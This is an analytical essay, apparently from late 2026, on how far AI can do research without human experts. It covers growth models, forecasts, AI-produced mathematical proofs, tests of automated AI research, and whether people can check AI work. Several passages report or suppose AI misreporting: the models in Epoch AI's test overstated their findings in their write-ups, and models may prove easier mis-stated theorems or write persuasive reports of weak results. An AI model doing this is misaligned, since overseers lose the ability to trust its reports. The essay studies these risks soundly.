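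Running more copies of an AI may not make up for poor research judgment, though. Tadepalli objects to simple growth models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If one good guess about which experiment to run is worth more than a hundred mediocre ones, AI has to become good at choosing experiments, and adding copies won't help.

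Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates how quickly the human-only part is shrinking from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes that AI takes over short tasks before long ones, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

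Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of them, though Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability. Human-only tasks were an obstacle in only about one simulation in seven. Slow growth in efficiency was a more common obstacle.

This is good evidence against a permanent human ceiling if the length of a task is a good guide to whether AI can do it. I am less sure that length is a good guide for research judgement. People can time and score METR's tasks, whereas choosing a research direction may take an afternoon and prove right or wrong only years later.

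The simulations also keep the number of human researchers fixed, and the human-only share of tasks shrinks but never reaches zero. Without people, research in this model would stop. The 49% therefore applies to AI research in which people still do a shrinking but essential part, and Tadepalli says full automation would need a different model.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls inputs like H "weak links". Jones points out that people have access to 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Suppose a result depends on 20 equally important tasks, again with σ at 0.5. Making 17 of them infinitely fast raises output less than sevenfold. Doing the same for two more brings the gain to twentyfold, and output stays limited until the last task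 is sped up too. Jones therefore expects large gains to arrive late, once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

History gives this view some support. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation's benefits therefore come mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Automation accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a Princeton talk on the work.

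In the fastest scenario Jones considers, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to one of Jones's talks, predicts at least 30%, because its author expects automation to come earlier. The dispute is about when AI will also decide what to test. Past automation can't settle it, because earlier machines left that decision to people.

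### Computing power as the limit

A shortage of chips could also limit progress. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use the hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the same kind of two-input function, whose inputs here are thinking, by people or AI, and computing power for research. If σ is below 1, extra thinking alone soon stops helping.

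Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their simpler version gives 2.58, which implies that the replacement is easy. But larger models may need larger experiments, and when Whitfill and Wu count experiments near the size of the best current models instead of raw computing power, the estimate is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

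These results come from 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every laboratory's research computing was always a third of its training computing, a ratio they took from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The two estimates differ so much that it's hard to draw any conclusion from them.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments are enough. Forethought argues that better algorithms let each experiment use less computation, so the same chips can run more of them. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, this doesn't help, because better algorithms improve the leading AI models by the same factor, and a realistic test has to match those models. But skill at extrapolating could help. A researcher who can predict how a large model will behave from tests a thousandth of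 its size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips.

Even a moderate dependence on chips would make an explosion much less likely. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, considers the case in which σ is exactly 1 and computing power has a weight of about two thirds. The effective returns to research then fall to about a third of their previous value, which would bring even the 1.89 for language models below 1.

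Scarce chips, like costly laboratory experiments, would slow human researchers too, so they don't make experts necessary. The stock of chips is also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. They also mention obstacles such as local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

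### From AI research to other fields

AI could get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to continue. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in fields like software and mathematics, where a computer can check results quickly. Computational chemistry might have breakthroughs while messier subjects move slowly.

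In that case, AI research could do without experts before medicine or materials science could. The gap might not last, because a narrow system searching for higher benchmark scores could discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples, which would help in almost any field. But the loop could also run out of easy gains. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a piece of low-level code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency.

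### Who expects full automation, and when

In 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) how likely it was that growth in the computing power effectively available to AI would triple in speed by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report a median answer of 20% from the experts and 8% from the superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, so they can't be used to measure how much opinion shifted.

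The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least the better part of a decade away. But by November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The main reason was mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without that ability. AI research may need it even less, since laboratories care much more about improving models than about theory. Patel also cites a friend's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Persistent AI that connects existing ideas might find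 many such missed opportunities.

This is a good argument that AI research has an unusually small H. It is weaker for fields that depend on new concepts, unless automated AI research first produces AI that is good at forming them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models are still less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and doesn't think they are ready to replace most workers.

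In a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50%, and thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

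Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil isn't sceptical about AI's abilities in general and expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027. Erdil doubts whether better AI could get many successive doublings out of a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks weaknesses such as the need for so much data will disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. Historical estimates of λ/β can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has yet observed a long run of progress on a fixed stock of chips.

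## How far has AI research got without expert help?

Forecasts of full automation assume that AI can do research with little help from people. The help it has had so far is easiest to see in mathematics, because many famous proofs appeared in 2026 and some of the people involved have described what they did. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) uses Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved a year, none with AI. In 2026, 13 were solved, all with AI, though one of those solutions is a candidate theory of quantum gravity and not a proof.

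### Who did what in the proofs of 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more such pairs. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*, the model was general-purpose and had no special training in mathematics, and OpenAI published the prompt that worked. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. OpenAI says the model worked autonomously from the prompt to the proof.

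The model still relied on expertise that people had written down. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) points out that the disproof uses algebraic number theory, which had no obvious connection with the problem. The essay argues that an expert in that subject who deliberately looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but that no such expert had a reason to look. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Gowers also observed that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", although he thinks no human should get credit for the solution.

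OpenAI's staff did much more steering on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can produce a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the seven, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave some groups of agents versions of the Navier–Stokes problem aimed at a proof, and other groups versions aimed at a disproof. They also had agents try easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

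Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from the other prize problems and showed them the Euler solution. They also switched to a newer version of the model when one became available, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pool the best insights from each group. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

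A manager with good general knowledge of mathematics could probably have made most of these interventions, and none of them supplied a new idea about fluids. The central idea came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years building flows out of infinitely many layers, each harmless alone, that together produce a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an external force too irregular for the prize rules. The AI systems worked out how to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

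The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that they had worked on related problems for almost a year, with models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, before a breakthrough on 15 August. Scientific American reported that Bubeck denied OpenAI had used their prompts or proofs. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but can't rule it out. Even if no data passed between the pair and OpenAI, the company might not have spent millions of dollars that week if it hadn't heard that somebody else was succeeding.

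Work on the Riemann hypothesis seems to have needed the most expert guidance. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies the best possible estimate of how many primes there are up to a given size. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to tackle it. Claude failed, but in the attempt it raised the share of zeros proven to lie where the hypothesis puts them from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined them.

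Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. He thought of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he found where in number theory they might work together. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish mathematicians.

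According to Quanta Magazine, the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI, unlike other recent AI results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt each. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, puts the number of October results at 706. Nobody has tested how much Alpöge mattered by giving the same model to someone who knows less number theory. The August attempt is the closest to such a test, but Anthropic's models may have improved since then.

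Nobody has written up the proof for human readers. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's four-page sketch of the ideas "reads like it was written by an insane person".

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. A research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run in early November, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture,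 reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, with Lean versions of both. The problem is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. The result means that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, which is defined like the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Since two companies' models proved it, success probably depended more on the strength of the models than on one talented person guiding them. But a company that hears of a rival's success also learns which problem is worth the computing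 time, as the Navier–Stokes case suggests.

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed on 4 December. The company's model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) reports that the six papers name only "OpenAI" as author and take two routes. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean has accepted the proof by one route. The other route uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich while working as a research mathematician. Morrison was delighted that the programme succeeded, in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), and has invited people to use their own AIs to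 work on the missing Lean proof.

### How much the human share mattered

Author lists are a poor guide to who contributed. OpenAI has named no human authors on its mathematical results since May. A spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one of these papers was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Neither practice shows how much time experts spent on the work.

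People now contribute partly by building the systems that agents work in. Anthropic reports that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes the instructions from Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, as fragments such as "Push Mazur to be done soon." But the same agents had failed before they had a platform to coordinate their work. They also had a 1995 account of the proof to follow, so their work was mostly translation rather than discovery.

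Aaronson concludes that AI has dethroned human theorem-provers, and after November it is hard to disagree. But his conclusion is only about proving theorems. People posed all six problems, most of them decades ago, and at least three of the solutions build on strategies that people had begun. Alpöge calls the Riemann argument a descendant of one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov.

It is less clear whether AI can invent the strategies too. Schneier on Security said that summer that AI was good at recombining existing ideas but weak at building deep new theory, and predicted that it would overcome this limit before long. The Riemann hypothesis should be a good test. Williams reports that Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof may well contain one or both, but it is so long and rough that nobody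 can say yet. It also came sooner than many people expected. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

### Attempts to automate AI research

AI has done worse when asked to advance its own field. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested whether models could invent a method of training AI as good as one that people had recently devised. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. Even with that advantage,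 they didn't fully solve the task.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that other researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had studied the questions rejected both results. Those researchers were among the best qualified to judge, although they may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions their own way. Two questions are also a very small sample. The study is still useful because it separates engineering from research. In the last section's terms, the agents supplied plenty of AI work but lacked the input that human expertise usually provides.

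Neither experiment shows what the strongest systems could do. OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes and used a model well ahead of anything it had released. Epoch AI spent thousands of dollars on models that both companies have since replaced. The 15% figure therefore should not be treated as a fixed ceiling. The overstated write-ups are more worrying, because a laboratory that relied on them would have needed someone to notice the overstatement.

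### Is AI research speeding up?

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its research. Its internal index of capability had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt. In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in recent gains.

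Both statements could be true. As ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more effort to keep a steady pace, and AI may be supplying that extra effort. Recent gains would then depend on AI even though the pace had not changed. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind. Still, a steady index is better evidence than an executive's remark about why the company's models are improving.

OpenAI's data suggest the opposite. During pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published its base models' loss over time on the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, an improvement that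 used to take a year takes less than two months. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

OpenAI's loss clearly began to fall faster, but we can't tell from the loss record whether AI was the cause. The acceleration overlaps with the months in which the company's agents came to run for more hours than its researchers worked, but much more computing power, better data or a single good human idea could also make loss fall faster. OpenAI itself places the big effect in the future, writing that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into better research judgement. DeepMind's index and OpenAI's loss measure different things at different companies, so AI could be speeding up one part of the work without yet speeding up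 the whole.

### Answers that a computer can check

AI's greatest successes have come where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research.

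Training is part of the reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success, so every attempt has to be judged. Lean, or a set of software tests, can check millions of attempts quickly. Judging a research plan requires either an expert, who is slow and sometimes wrong, or the outcome, which may take years. A model trained on hurried human judgments may also learn to write persuasive reports of weak results.

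Checking matters just as much when the model is at work. If one attempt in a thousand at a hard problem succeeds, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one right answer, which Lean will identify. A reviewer who recognises every right answer but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones would, on average, accept about five right answers and 50 wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in eleven would be right. Improving that ratio requires better agents or a better reviewer, not just more agents.

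AI research falls between mathematics and open-ended work. A computer can measure whether a new training method helps, as Epoch AI's percentages show, but each measurement requires a training run. If a run costs $10, a budget of $5,000 buys 500 attempts, and in the example above the chance of at least one success drops from 99% to 39%. Good judgement about which experiments to run therefore matters more, as it does in a chemistry laboratory.

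People draw different conclusions from this pattern. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", and that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right if the acceleration is narrow, which Cunningham and colleagues think more likely in the near term.

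### Psychology experiments run by agents

Testing an idea in an experimental science requires observing the world, which takes time. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *AUTO-PSYCH*, chose a subject where observations can be made quickly. They had agents study which sequences of coin flips look random to people. HTTHHHTH looks more random to most people than HTHTHTHT, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

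The agents, which ran on a version of Google's Gemini, wrote theories as small programs that predict which of two sequences a person will pick. To design an experiment, they generated 100 to 300 candidate questions and kept those whose answers would best distinguish the rival theories. They then put the experiment online, recruited 40 participants through a crowdsourcing website and collected the answers. Another agent looked for patterns the best theory failed to reproduce, and the system proposed new theories to account for them.

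The researchers ran the whole process three times, with three experiments in each run. Collecting the data took 25 to 48 minutes per experiment. Every run ended with a theory that fitted people's choices better than four theories from the literature, though in one run the improvement was slight. The best theory predicted 83% of the variation that any theory could have explained. It scores a sequence by how far its share of heads and its rate of switching differ from those of an ideal random sequence.

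This is real automated research, but experts set it up. Prystawski and colleagues picked the question, wrote the four starting theories and gave the agents a strict template for the experiments. The winning theory refines one of those four. The starting theories were adaptations of published ones, so beating them is easier than beating the best work in the field. Within those limits, the agents decided what to test next without human help.

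Few sciences can get an answer in 48 minutes. Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, also formed hypotheses, chose experiments and carried them out, but it had to wait for the yeast to grow. A drug trial can take years, however quickly an agent designs it. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that machines can now automate the individual parts of science and that the hard problem is integrating them. King, who led the work on Adam, still considers people better at the parts of experiments that rely on tacit knowledge and at finding questions that are "important rather than merely tractable".

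### Is the gap closing?

AI went from the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis in six months, but this is little evidence of progress on work that can't be checked automatically, since Lean can check both kinds of proof. The same limitation applies to the acceleration in pretraining, because a computer measures loss automatically. Even within mathematics, AI has advanced faster at proving theorems than at explaining them. On 20 November mathematicians announced three AI-assisted results, and according to Torres, Tao ranked them by how well people had understood them. A proof about the Euler equations was readable, one about Navier–Stokes was readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

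Researchers can narrow the gap by turning more open-ended work into tasks a computer can score, even if AI gets no better at open-ended work itself. The coin-flip experiments did this by expressing psychological theories as programs and testing their predictions on new data. The same approach could work wherever theories make numerical predictions and experiments are cheap. It won't help much with deciding whether a question was worth asking. Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to that kind of judgement. Repeating their study with more than two questions and the strongest models of late 2026 would be more informative about the gap than another proof of a famous theorem.

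## Can people check and maintain work they did not do?

Even people who expect AI to do most technical work often reserve checking and maintaining the results for humans. A field could manage with few experts, or perhaps none, if people can do these jobs without being able to do the original work. But if checking takes as much skill as doing the work, the field still needs people who could have done it themselves.

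Whether people can check and maintain work they did not do depends largely on how much of the checking a machine can do. A computer can check every step of a proof. It can also help estimate what a theorem means for a bank's security, but someone still has to decide what the bank should do. Software tests can show that a program works, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone will be able to change it safely later.

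### What Lean leaves unchecked

Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant, and the mistakes can be easy to miss. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example. Two lines of code seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

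Lean would at least reject any proof of this version. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous, because an AI system can prove the easier theorem and readers may take it for the harder one.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with its informal version easily, but some statements rely on thousands of lines of definitions. As of November 2026, the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library, Mathlib, did not yet contain. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. A specialist reading 100 lines an hour would need 56 hours to read them, and Buzzard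 had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. However, a proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because a list that covers too much makes the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

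Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October release consisted of 722 papers by Xena's count, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could wrongly assume that the code proves the conjecture.

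### What people read in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case for human checkers because its formal statement takes only two lines. If the zeta function is zero at a point s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. By contrast, Levent Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean are nearly seven times the size of Mathlib, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts at about 2.5 million lines.

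People had written and vetted this statement before the AI proof existed, so nobody had to trust Claude's account of what it had proved. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, 2025) describes this work, which covers both the hypothesis and the definition of the zeta function.

The rest of the checking took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Using several checkers matters because Lean had a bug in 2026 that could let it accept a false proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is consistent.

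*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 separate files, all of which passed. One program checked the entire proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and an Anthropic model had also helped write the proof. However, the verdicts came from fixed checking programs rather than from the agent, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can rerun them.

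No human has read the 17 million lines, as Pagel points out, and the checkers can't explain any new ideas the lines contain. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but regards this belief as "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proof himself. Most of what mathematicians believe about other fields also rests on authority, and a Lean proof is easier to recheck than a colleague's reliability. Friedman's point is a good reason to want explanations, though it gives little reason to doubt the theorem.

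Checking a proof in Lean therefore takes far less expertise than finding it, if people have already agreed on the definitions. Such agreement may become less common. Hales reports on a project that aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code and asks people to imagine "the next one trillion lines". People can't vet the definitions in a library of that size as carefully as they vetted Mathlib's. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

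AI could do some of the vetting. Two systems could each write a formal statement of the same theorem from a paper, then try to prove the two versions equivalent. This would expose a careless slip in one version, but not a misunderstanding common to both. An expert might spot that misunderstanding, especially if they knew what the theorem was for.

### What the lattice results meant

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard math problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The US government has adopted two lattice systems, ML-KEM for encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, to keep data safe from future quantum computers. One of the papers describes a new quantum attack on the kind of problem both systems rely on. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already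 uses ML-KEM, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

Lean confirmed that the proofs establish their formal statements. Anthropic says only AI models have compared those statements with the papers, so people did not do even the part of the checking that they did for the Riemann hypothesis. Even if the statements matched the papers perfectly, a bank still could not tell whether to worry, because the theorem describes how the computing resources needed for an attack grow, and the bank needs to know how much an attack on its own system would take.

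Two numbers matter for that cost. A structured lattice has a degree, n, which is the size of each component, and a rank, k, which is the number of components. Leaving out less important factors, the new attack takes about this many steps:

n^(p(k) · log n)

Here p(k) is a polynomial in the rank. If p(k) were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the attack would take 2^64 steps at n = 256 and 2^100 at n = 1,024. If the number of steps instead doubled with every unit of n, it would rise from 2^256 to 2^1,024. So increasing n would add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

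However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get extra security by raising k. This also raises p(k), which is in the exponent. If p(k) were 16, an invented figure, the computation needed at n = 256 would rise from 2^64 to 2^1,024. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far less computation, and even they are far beyond practical reach.

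The panel then gave advice that could not be derived from a theorem. It expected researchers to improve the attack, but left open whether the improvements would threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also urged standards bodies to approve more systems with different mathematical foundations, even if those systems were less efficient.

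Others reached similar conclusions but emphasised different things. The US standards agency NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advised those already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change of keys could introduce a worse mistake. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, who thought the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone could improve how the cost grows with rank.

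An AI could probably have made the cost estimate, and the panel did use AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost. Anthropic's own paper also says the attack is impractical against ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is less clear whether a model could have predicted how far the attack would improve, but the panel didn't claim to know this either. A model could have written a sensible list of options for the panel's advice, but how much speed to give up to guard against a future attack depends partly on what people want to protect.

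I doubt the public would have trusted an AI's assessment on its own that week. People had been claiming online for days that somebody had broken RSA, an older system that still protects much of the internet. If Claude had said its own attack was harmless, the statement would have come from a company with an obvious interest in calming people down. Statements from Anthropic's human employees would have had the same problem, so part of the distrust would have been of an interested party, not of machines.

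Even independent experts had trouble. The panel's members came from universities and industry, and had reputations to lose if they were wrong. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, observes that announcing the panel fed the rumours, because people took its existence as a sign of catastrophe. Knodel still advises journalists and policymakers to turn to independent cryptographers and standards bodies, and argues that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily establish the security implications people attribute to it.

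A model from a rival company could offer a second opinion, and people might come to trust such models if their assessments held up for years, but someone has to judge whether they did. The panel's members could judge this because they had spent their careers designing and attacking cryptographic systems. If nobody did that work any more, a panel in 2046 could still take responsibility for a statement, but its members might have to repeat an AI's estimate without being able to question it.

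### Naur's theory of programs

Software usually has no theorem that captures everything its users want, and it keeps changing. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur started from this need for change and concluded that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem, and that producing the program comes second. By "theory" he meant an understanding of the program that lets someone explain why each part is as it is and see how a new demand would fit.

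In Naur's best example, a second group of programmers set out to extend a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. They had the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the first group, which had written it. Even so, in several important cases they proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and would have ruined its simple structure. The first group spotted these problems at once and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over without the first group's guidance, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

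In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. People notice only when they ask for changes and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, a program that agents wrote and no person studied is dead from the start, unless an agent can have the theory too.

### Cognitive and comprehension debt

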